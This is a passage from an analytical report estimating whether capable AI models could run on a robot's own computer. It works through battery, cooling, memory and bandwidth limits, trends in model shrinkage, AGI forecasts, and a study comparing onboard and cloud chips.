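Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid robot's battery at about 2 kilowatt-hours. The whole machine draws a few hundred watts in normal motion and one or two kilowatts at peak. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor adds 40 to 130 watts, while a current datacentre chip draws 1,200 to 1,400. Dividing the battery's energy by the total power gives the running time, here for a body that uses 300 watts:

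| Load | Total power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Body alone | 300 W | 6.7 hours |
| Body and Thor at its lowest setting | 340 W | 5.9 hours |
| Body and Thor at its highest setting | 430 W | 4.7 hours |
| Body and one 1.3 kW datacentre chip | 1,600 W | 1.25 hours |
| Body and five such chips | 6,800 W | 18 minutes |

Chiam and colleagues write that a datacentre chip would flatten the battery "in minutes", but by their own figures, a robot with one chip could run for an hour and a quarter. That is a short shift, but it could be workable if the robot swapped batteries. The claim is closer to the truth for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would need five chips and leave the robot with 18 minutes at full power. Chips serving a single conversation would draw less, because they would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

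Cooling is a harder problem. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which datacentres remove from these chips with liquid. A robot would have to release the heat into the air around it. If the air warmed by 15°C on its way through, removing 1.3 kilowatts would take about 70 litres of air a second, which is roughly what a kitchen extractor fan moves and ten times what Thor needs.

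Weight is also a problem. Battery packs store around 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so running a 1.3-kilowatt chip without shortening the robot's 6.7-hour day would require another 8.7 kilowatt-hours, or about 43 kilograms of battery. Many humanoids weigh only 60 or 70 kilograms in total, and a heavier one would need more power to walk. Thor at its highest setting would need a little over 4 kilograms of extra battery.

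These limits apply to a machine built roughly like a person. An electric car with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery could run five datacentre chips for more than 11 hours while parked, and it already has a liquid cooling system. If a car counts as a robot, today's largest open models could run inside one. Fitting them into a robot that can walk up to a desk and pick up a mug is much harder.

### What Thor can hold and how fast it can run

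A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, about four times Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory. None of the models in the first table would fit. Even the smallest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is 14 gigabytes too large, and the robot would also need memory for the software that controls its arms.

A model with 62 billion parameters takes up 31 gigabytes and fits easily, but it would run slowly. Its top speed depends on Thor's memory bandwidth, which NVIDIA's datasheet puts at 273 gigabytes a second:

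tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

For a model that uses all 62 billion parameters for every token, this gives 273 ÷ 31, or about 9 tokens a second. A model of the same kind that filled Thor's memory could generate only about two. Thor can therefore store far more parameters than it can read at conversational speed.

A model that activates only some of its parameters for each token makes better use of the memory. A model with 200 billion parameters that used 6 billion per token would take up 100 gigabytes, leaving 28 for the cameras and the movement model. Thor would read only 3 gigabytes per token, so it could generate about 90 tokens a second.

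By the same formula, a Thor with enough memory to hold the large models would run Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5 tokens a second, Ergo at 10 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 34. Memory capacity is therefore the main obstacle for V4.1-Flash, while Kimi would also need faster memory.

Actual speeds are often well below these limits. NVIDIA reports that Thor runs Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, at 35 tokens a second. The formula gives a limit of about 180 tokens a second at 4 bits per parameter, or 45 at 16 bits.

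Speculative decoding can increase the speed. A small, quick network guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens for each time its parameters are read. V4.1-Flash uses a version of this method. The gain is smaller when the tokens use different experts, because the chip then has to read more experts per pass.

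A robot could also keep the parameters on a solid-state drive, which Thor supports, but reading them quickly enough would be difficult. A drive weighing a few grams can hold any of these models, but even two fast drives together would supply only about 28 gigabytes a second. At that speed, Ergo would produce about one token a second if none of the experts it needed were already in memory.

For models that predict video, the limit is computing speed. Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA's DreamZero needed two datacentre processors, with about twenty times Thor's computing power, to run roughly seven times a second. If Thor ran it at a twentieth of that speed, each new plan would take nearly three seconds but cover only 1.6 seconds of movement. The model fits in Thor's memory, but the robot would keep stopping to wait for its next plan.

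### Other computers a robot might carry

According to NVIDIA, its robot computer Thor has twice the memory and more than 7.5 times the AI computing power of the previous model, AGX Orin. Memory bandwidth rose by only a third, from 205 to 273 gigabytes a second, so the extra computing power helps much more with video and camera images than with a language model's reasoning.

Some new robot chips have less memory than Thor. NVIDIA plans to sell the T3000, with 32 gigabytes, from early 2027. It has the same bandwidth as Thor at about half the size and power, and NVIDIA presents it as a way to save money while memory is expensive. The robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots have trimmed their software by up to 15 gigabytes so that they can buy a 32-gigabyte Orin instead of a 64-gigabyte one. DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (2026) describes a similar shift across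 the industry, from peak computing speed towards efficiency within limits on power, cost and delay. A chip that sells well in robots may therefore be far smaller than the largest one a robot could carry.

Tesla designs its own chips for its cars and its Optimus humanoid. Elon Musk said in 2025 that the next one, AI5, would be best for models of up to about 250 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest of these would take 125 gigabytes, so the chip would need about as much memory as Thor. The Chinese carmaker XPeng said the same year that its IRON humanoid would carry three of its Turing chips, each able to run a model of up to 30 billion parameters. XPeng advertises 2,250 trillion operations a second for the three together, but companies quote such totals for different number formats, so the figure doesn't show that IRON's computer is faster than Thor.

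A desktop computer comes closer to holding a leading model than any of these. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio was available with 512 gigabytes of memory and 819 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. It weighs under 4 kilograms and draws at most about 270 watts. In March 2025 the Apple researcher Awni Hannun ran a 4-bit version of DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on one at more than 20 tokens a second.

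With such a computer, a robot with a 300-watt body would have about three and a half hours of battery life. The computer could hold V4.1-Flash, which rivals the leading models on many tests, and its bandwidth would allow up to about 100 tokens a second. It is already portable, though engineers would still have to protect it from knocks and find room for its fans, and the computer alone cost nearly $10,000. Thor has 128 gigabytes because of a choice about price and size, and a robot could carry more memory than that.

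### Thor and the brain estimates

Judged by FLOP/s alone, Thor looks powerful enough to match a brain. Its 10¹⁵ FLOP/s equals the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, though it is about a hundredth of the latest Metaculus median.

Thor has less margin on memory. It could hold the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes now allows for a person's knowledge, but reading all of it would take more than a third of a second, so an AGI that had to read its entire memory at every step of thought would be slow.

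If Byrnes is wrong and an AGI has to store something for each of the brain's synapses, one Thor isn't nearly enough. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of about 780 Thors. Reading one byte for each of 10¹⁴ signals a second would take the combined bandwidth of 366 Thors, which would use 48 kilowatts at full power.

Comparisons in FLOP/s also flatter Thor, because a language model holding one conversation leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units waiting for memory.

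### The extra cost of learning

All these figures are for a model that has finished training. One that kept changing its parameters would need much more memory.

In the usual training method, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, and so does its gradient, the number that shows which way to adjust the parameter. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times what a 4-bit model needs to run. A 62-billion-parameter model would need about 1,000 gigabytes, and a trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each training step.

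A model with 8 billion parameters would fill Thor's memory, but a smaller one could still learn this way. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts scenes and actions, would take up 64 gigabytes. NVIDIA says developers can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day.

Engineers often avoid most of this memory use by freezing the main model and training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. In 2023 Dettmers and colleagues used a method called QLoRA to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits, on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. They calculated that ordinary training would have needed more than 780 gigabytes. Thor has enough memory to do the same.

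Thor might also be fast enough to train an adapter overnight. Suppose a robot saved a million tokens of experience each day. Training an adapter on them would take about six operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁷ in total. If Thor did 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its 4-bit speed and kept its arithmetic units busy 30% of the time, it would finish in about an hour and a half, and could do so while the robot charged.

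But an adapter may not be enough for an AGI. In 2024 Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full training on programming and mathematics. Models trained with adapters generally learned less, but they also forgot less of what they had known before. That could work well for remembering where the mugs go. Learning a trade over a year may require changes that a small adapter can't hold, though, and nobody has yet shown how much of a model would have to change.

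### How far hardware could improve

The Next Web's *Your robot can’t be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already* argues that no single onboard computer can reason like a leading model, respond in real time and work without a network all at once. It calls this limit "closer to a law" than an engineering detail, anchored in physics and energy. The limit applies to most robots on sale today, but the figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't support calling it a law.

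Kimi would need about 4 trillion operations a second to produce 20 tokens a second. Thor can do 250 times that, and at its best efficiency the arithmetic would use about half a watt. The chip would also have to read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory, which would take 10 to 40 watts at 10 to 40 picojoules a byte, a reasonable range for current memory chips. Keeping 1,400 gigabytes of memory switched on would add to that, but none of this requires kilowatts. The robot would need 11 times Thor's memory and about four times its bandwidth.

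Chiam and colleagues list 32 gigabytes of memory for Jetson Xavier, 64 for Orin and 128 for Thor. NVIDIA has released a new generation every three or four years. If each new generation doubled the memory again, a Jetson could hold Kimi in the late 2030s. High memory prices could delay this, while a manufacturer willing to pay more could install enough memory sooner. By then the best models may be larger or smaller.

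Arithmetic could become much more energy-efficient before it reaches a physical limit. In 2023 Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could eventually do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, some 200 times more than the chips of the time. Thor's rating works out at 8 × 10¹² per joule, about 1/600 of that limit. Most of this gain would do little for a robot whose speed was limited by its memory, so several groups are trying to bring memory and arithmetic together.

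One approach does the arithmetic inside the memory. In 2023 Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described a chip that stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of memory cells. A voltage across a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the circuit multiplies and adds without moving the parameters. Five chips ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million parameters with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 60,000 times as many parameters. The design reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, only about 50% better than Thor's rating, although Thor rarely gets near its rating in a single conversation.

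IBM's NorthPole chip keeps digital memory next to each of its computing cores. In a 2024 test, 16 of these chips ran a 3-billion-parameter language model and produced each token in under a millisecond. They were 73 times as energy-efficient as the graphics chip with the next shortest delay. But each chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so holding Kimi at 4 bits would take more than 6,000 of them.

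Neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on the brain, save energy by working only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024 from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts. In 2025 Abreu and colleagues reported preliminary results for a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2. It ran up to three times as fast as conventional models on a small graphics chip and used half the energy, which is a useful gain but still far from the brain's efficiency.

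The largest measured gains come from building a model's parameters into the chip's wiring. Taalas did this in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user and draws roughly 200 watts, or about a hundredth of a joule per token. Thor running the same model at 4 bits could produce at most 68 tokens a second, using almost 2 joules per token at full power. A robot doesn't need 17,000 tokens a second, so a slower version of the chip could use far less power.

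Space is the main difficulty. The chip covers about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can make, and holds only 8 billion parameters. At that density, a 62-billion-parameter model would need eight chips, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 350. Taalas expects later designs to hold more, and AI may speed up their design. In 48 hours, Kimi K3 designed a chip that ran a tiny language model at 8,700 tokens a second in simulation, but that chip has only 0.277 megabytes of memory, enough for about half a million 4-bit parameters.

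A hard-wired model also can't change its main parameters. Taalas leaves room on the chip for adapters, so a robot could still learn where the mugs go, but upgrading the model would mean replacing the chip.

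## How fast capable models shrink, and what forecasters expect

Smaller models, like better chips, could help fit a general model into a robot. In June 2023 the leading chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. A year later Google released Gemma 2, which had 27 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than GPT-4 in blind comparisons by the public, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Gemma 2 needed about a sixty-seventh of the memory and could run on one gaming graphics card. If the first AGI filled a datacentre and then shrank this quickly, an equally capable model could run inside a robot only a year or two later.

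### From the datacentre to a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best AI models overall with the best open-weight models that fit in the memory of a single NVIDIA gaming card. It assumed 4-bit parameters and left room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, which limited models to 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090. On average, models within those limits matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

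| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at postgraduate level | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

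For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 had scored 75%.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Its size limits are also too high for models that reason at length. A model that writes 20,000 tokens, as some already did in 2025, needs more than twice the memory that Epoch AI allowed for storing the conversation. By the same formula, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

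Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings on the subject up to October 2026, includes no later measurement for gaming cards. Other test scores suggest that the gap may now be wider. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Two models small enough for a gaming card, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, each scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). In August 2025 the best small model scored 53 and the leader, GPT-5, scored 69.

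Scores from the old and new versions of the index aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same Qwen model 52 points on the previous version, and harder questions can make a gap look larger. But the new version also increased the best open-weight model's deficit from 3 points to 12, which would make sense if developers had tuned their open models to the old questions.

Some users claimed that small Qwen models were nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus. After using them in a small software company, Ellis (2026) disagrees in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis can't trust the model to work unsupervised because it gets stuck in endless loops and makes things up. Both problems are most noticeable when Ellis quantises the model to fit a gaming card. This is one person's experience,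 but a robot that clears desks all day also has to work without somebody checking each step.

### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Competition between companies and cheaper hardware explain some of this decline. Excluding those two effects, Thompson estimates that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about three each year.

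A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model. A company can also lower its price by cutting its profit margin or by serving more people each time a chip reads the model from memory. Neither would help a robot that runs a model on its own computer, only for itself. Thompson's factor of three is closer to what a robot designer needs, but it still measures cost, not size.

Training is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training computation each year. This mainly helps whoever builds the model, and a robot benefits only if the finished model is smaller. The usual approximation is:

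training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

If developers split a sixfold annual reduction equally between parameters and data, the model would become √6, or about 2.4, times smaller each year. If they cut only the data, the model wouldn't shrink.

### The gap between open and closed models

A robot maker that doesn't own a leading model has to wait for someone to publish the weights of a comparable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi's gap had grown from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, because the count rises every day until a better open model appears.

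The delay hasn't fallen steadily. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months on its own combined index from January to May 2026.

Other tests show longer delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar gap for earlier models of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This again suggests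 that public tests make open models look more capable than they are.

One of Epoch AI's tests is closer to a robot's work. Models answer questions on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Epoch AI reports that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. A robot's planning layer needs this kind of spatial reasoning, but the test doesn't measure physical skills such as turning a screw.

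A model can be easy to download and still far too large for a robot. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's new index, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8 27B, but it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, about 100 times as much as Qwen. The open-weight gap therefore shows when a company could obtain a model, but the company would still have to shrink it to fit in a robot.

### Why models shrink

Distillation has produced some of the clearest gains. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, according to figures Epoch AI collected. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on the outputs of R1, its much larger reasoning model, and by January 2025 the distilled model scored 62%. In May 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer R1 scored 61%, nearly matching the earlier model on this test with a quarter of the parameters.

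Small models also improve when developers train them for longer. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study calculated that training a model to a given ability takes the least computation with roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models use about 400 tokens per parameter, some 20 times as many, and that the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year. The extra training costs more, but it lets a smaller model do the job of a larger one, which saves money every time somebody runs it.

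This growth can't continue for long on human writing alone. At 400 tokens per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 11 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds around 300 trillion tokens of usable text. If the ratio kept growing 3.1-fold a year, a model of this size would need all of it within three years. Developers can generate more text with other models or choose better text instead of more.

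Quantisation can shrink a model only so far. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 makes a model four times smaller, but another fourfold cut would leave only one bit. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen3.8 27B cut to 7.2 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but its score on a test of routing requests fell from 19 out of 47 to 12. All the lost marks came from one field of the answer. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but the result shows how compression can damage one skill and leave others intact.

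Activating only part of a model saves time more than memory. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5, a Chinese model that uses 2.77 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token, scored 11 on the new index. A 30-billion-parameter model from Meta scored 6. MiniCPM5 could run much faster on a robot's computer than Qwen3.8 27B, which activates all its parameters, but it scored only about half as high.

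### What could stop the shrinking

A parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies so they could count exactly how many facts each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits made no difference, but reducing it to 4 bits cut the knowledge to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

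If each parameter holds 2 bits of knowledge, 27 billion parameters could hold nearly 7 gigabytes. Byrnes originally estimated that a person knows 10 gigabytes, which would require 40 billion parameters. Thor could easily store that many at 8 bits each. His later upper limit of 100 gigabytes would require 400 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fill 400 gigabytes, more than three times Thor's memory. Real knowledge may compress better than invented biographies, because real facts often help to predict one another.

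Today's small models do badly on factual tests. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B correctly answered 17% of a set of difficult questions and Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12%. Few adults would do well on such questions either, so a low score doesn't rule out AGI. But an AGI needs enough everyday knowledge to recognise when something is wrong.

A robot doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters, because it can look facts up in stored text. The text of English Wikipedia takes up roughly 25 gigabytes when compressed, which fits on a cheap solid-state drive. The robot could also store the manual for every dishwasher on the market and open the right one when it found a leak. Nanbeige's model declined to answer 71% of the factual questions, and this caution would be useful in a robot with stored references, since each refusal could prompt a search.

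In principle, a robot could also keep rarely used parameters, such as those in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lookup table, in slower, cheaper memory.

Looking things up works best when the robot already knows what to look for. A lazy yellow flame in a gas boiler can be a sign of carbon monoxide. Someone who knows this will open a window and call an engineer, but others would have no reason to consult the manual. A library can replace much of a model's knowledge of rare facts, but the model still needs enough general knowledge to recognize that the flame might signal a problem.

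Small models can make up for their size by writing out more reasoning steps, which saves memory but takes time. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B wrote an average of 110,000 tokens for each task in the index, and Nanbeige's model wrote 158,000. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that the fastest small desktop machine in one comparison ran the Qwen model at 19.8 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, the average task would take more than an hour and a half. Thor's memory bandwidth would limit the model to about the same speed.

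The index uses difficult office, coding and science tasks, which require much more reasoning than a robot would need to collect mugs. A sparse model would also be quicker. Artificial Analysis reports 84,000 tokens per task for MiniCPM5, which Thor could in principle produce in about seven minutes. But if future gains come mainly from longer reasoning, a model could fit in a robot's memory long before it could run fast enough to be useful.

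### A timetable for one robot

The measured trends allow a rough estimate of when a robot could match today's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, without a network connection. Anthropic released that model in November 2026. The estimate assumes the robot has a computer like Thor, which draws up to 130 watts.

Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months would put a model with benchmark scores similar to Fable 5.2's on a gaming card between May and November 2027. A longer lag is also plausible. In a talk described by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He considers this prediction conservative. GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the closed models on AISI's cybersecurity tests. Together, the two delays make a lag of about two years, which would put a model as capable as Fable 5.2 on a gaming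 card in late 2028.

Any model that fits in the card's 32 gigabytes would also fit in Thor's 128. The difficulty is speed, because the RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes a second, about 6.6 times as much as Thor. To run as fast on Thor, a model would have to use 6.6 times fewer parameters per token. If better algorithms reduce that number threefold each year, in line with Thompson's estimate for cost, the extra wait is:

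log 6.6 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.7 years

A sparse model might avoid this wait by using Thor's larger memory to hold more parameters while reading fewer of them for each token. The table shows how the date changes with the assumptions.

| Lag to a gaming card | What makes up for Thor's slower memory | Gaming card | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A sparse model, with no extra wait | May 2027 | May 2027 |
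| 1 year | Active parameters fall threefold a year | November 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 2 years | Active parameters fall threefold a year | November 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2 years | Active parameters fall by a factor of 1.5 a year | November 2028 | Mid-2033 |
| 2 years | Only the hardware improves | November 2028 | About 2051 |

The 2051 date assumes that models stop shrinking once they fit on a gaming card, and that memory bandwidth rises by a third with each new Jetson, as it did from Orin to Thor. At one generation every three and a half years, Jetson would take 23 years to match the card's bandwidth. A manufacturer could match it much sooner by paying for faster memory.

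A robot could carry the gaming card. The card draws up to 575 watts, so a robot whose body uses another 300 watts could run for a little over two hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, or less counting the rest of the computer. If slower thinking were acceptable, the robot could run the model on Thor as soon as the model was small enough to fit on the card.

At the measured rates, a robot on Thor-class hardware would match Fable's benchmark scores in about 2029 or 2030. Ellis's experience suggests that matching Fable's reliability would take longer.

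Extending trends in this way can also produce impossible results. In August 2025, the best model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card was 79 points behind GPT-5 on LM Arena. Epoch AI found that small models were gaining 125 points a year and the leading models 80. If both rates continued, the small models would overtake the leading models in about May 2027. That is impossible, because a datacentre could run the small model too.

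Fable 5.2 also falls short of AGI on the capable-adult definition. To estimate when an AGI could run in a robot, we would have to take the date when one first ran in a datacentre and add a similar delay, between six months and about six and a half years in the cases where models keep shrinking. This assumes that an AGI would shrink as chatbots have. It might shrink more slowly if learning on the job required it to store a lot of experience or keep adjusting its parameters. If it came from the kind of new method Byrnes expects, it might fit in a robot almost immediately.

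### A moving frontier and a fixed human level

A robot may never run the best AI available. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its combined capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Developers can also use any method that improves small models to improve large ones. A datacentre can then provide more memory, allow longer reasoning and run thousands of copies.

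Human ability doesn't improve nearly that fast. If a capable adult corresponds to some fixed score, a small model has to reach that score only once. Phones reached this point in chess years ago. A phone can beat the world champion even though a larger computer running the same program can beat the phone.

Whether AGI could run inside a single robot therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If it means matching a capable adult, a constant lag behind datacentre models only delays the robot. If people start using the term for whatever the best systems can do, the robot will always fall short. Mollick's definition is closer to a fixed standard, but it compares AI with human experts across most intellectual work, so a small model would need much more specialist knowledge to meet it than to match a capable adult.

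The fixed standard helps only if small models can reach it. If an adult's knowledge and skills take more parameters than a robot can hold, further training won't make them fit, and the robot will need more memory. The trends so far don't show how many parameters are needed, because no model of any size has yet met the capable-adult definition.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The Metaculus forecast covered earlier is about how much computing an AGI will need, while other surveys are about when AGI, or something similar, will arrive. One of the most detailed is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records).

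Its broadest milestone is an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it does, expected it in 2047. The median expert gave a similar probability and expected it in 2050.

These dates are easy to misread. If there is an 80% chance of the milestone this century, and half of that probability falls before 2047, the chance of reaching it by 2047 is about 40%. The chance would not pass 50% until some time after 2047.

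The milestone is also much harder than matching a capable adult. Few people are in the top tenth of even one profession, and this system would have to surpass that level in all of them, from tax law to structural engineering. An AGI that only had to match a capable adult could therefore arrive well before 2047. But the milestone excludes jobs that are mainly physical, so an AI could reach it and still be unable to make milk tea.

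Respondents to the same survey also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half at the time of the survey. Superforecasters therefore expected AI to succeed at day-long software tasks nearly 20 years before they expected it to surpass professionals in every kind of desk work.

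If the 2047 estimate is right, the few years needed to shrink a model matter little. Robot computers would also have gone through five or six more generations by then. But if AGI arrives in 2028, those few years could determine whether robots in the early 2030s need a datacentre.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%.

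In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These misses are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the 2026 survey's medians, but it isn't clear how much earlier. Both come from mathematics, where progress may be unusually fast. Competition problems have definite answers, so developers can train models on similar problems and reward correct solutions automatically. The judgment that Epoch AI's trial tasks required is much harder to test automatically, and so is a trainee's ability to learn a job over several months.

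Forecasts of general ability have a longer and worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Early programs had already proved theorems in logic, and Simon assumed that other kinds of work would soon follow. Sixty years later, machines can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but even the best machines still can't reliably operate a cash register.

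## Measured comparisons of onboard and remote computing

No robot today is close to AGI, but engineers can run the same robot software on different computers and count how often the robot succeeds. In the broadest such comparison, a March 2026 study, Pohland and colleagues split the dish errand into the skills it requires and tested each one on small computers that a robot could carry, on nearby machines and in a datacentre.

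### The same jobs on different chips

Stretch 3, a $25,000 robot with wheels and one arm, had to find out whether someone had left the lab door open. TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled base with a camera, built a map labelled with the objects it saw and, in a separate task, drove round a corner towards an obstacle that wasn't on its map. π0.5 controlled a pair of SO-101 tabletop arms, which cost about $300 each and had 70 seconds to pass a tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The fifth workload was DreamZero, which ran on recorded video of a robot reaching for a frying pan.

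Pohland and colleagues repeated each task 20 times. They compared the onboard chips with an A100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, over a connection with a round-trip time under 15 milliseconds.

| Job | Measure | A100 in the cloud | Thor | Orin, 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping 30 seconds of video | Time relative to the A100 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Checking the door | Average time | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
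| Avoiding the hidden obstacle | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passing the tape | Success | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| One DreamZero prediction | Average time | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | Too large to run |

The study's summary makes onboard chips sound worse than these results do. It reports that mapping and planning can be up to 383% slower on a robot, which is the Orin's result for mapping. It also reports that slower chips cut manipulation accuracy by 50%, which is the Orin's drop of 50 percentage points in success rate on the tape task. The reported 30% drop in obstacle avoidance comes from a still smaller chip, the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano. Thor was slower than the A100 at mapping and planning but matched its success rate on both tasks that had one.

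The Orin failed at the tape task because it took 440 milliseconds to compute each action chunk, compared with 144 on Thor and 60 on the A100. The arms finished one chunk before the next was ready, so they moved in jerks. Most failures happened while the arms were picking up the tape or handing it over, when an error of a few centimetres was enough to make them drop it.

The Orin also had too little memory. The operating system and all the workloads except DreamZero needed about 50 gigabytes together, and the Orin had 32. It could load each model when needed, but every swap would take many seconds. Thor has more than enough memory for all of these. DreamZero alone used over 120 gigabytes, although its 14 billion parameters take up only 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The rest is presumably working space and supporting software, much of which engineers could trim. Until they do, a robot can need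 far more memory than its model's parameters take up.

According to the summary, larger onboard chips such as Thor also drain batteries up to 160% faster. This is an estimate for Stretch 3, based on the chips' measured power use. Stretch has a 216-watt-hour battery, and its motors and sensors use about 30 watts. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi sending its data to a remote computer, it would run for six hours. Draining the battery 160% faster would reduce that to 2.3 hours, which implies that the onboard computer draws about 64 watts. Replacing the Raspberry Pi with the same computer in a humanoid whose body uses 300 watts would shorten its running time by only about 16%.

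Six of the study's seven authors work for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's research blog, presents the findings as evidence that moving AI off the robot can improve task success. The study found this improvement for a robot with an Orin but not for one with a Thor, and concluded that no single place for the computer is best for every job.

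### Delay and compressed video

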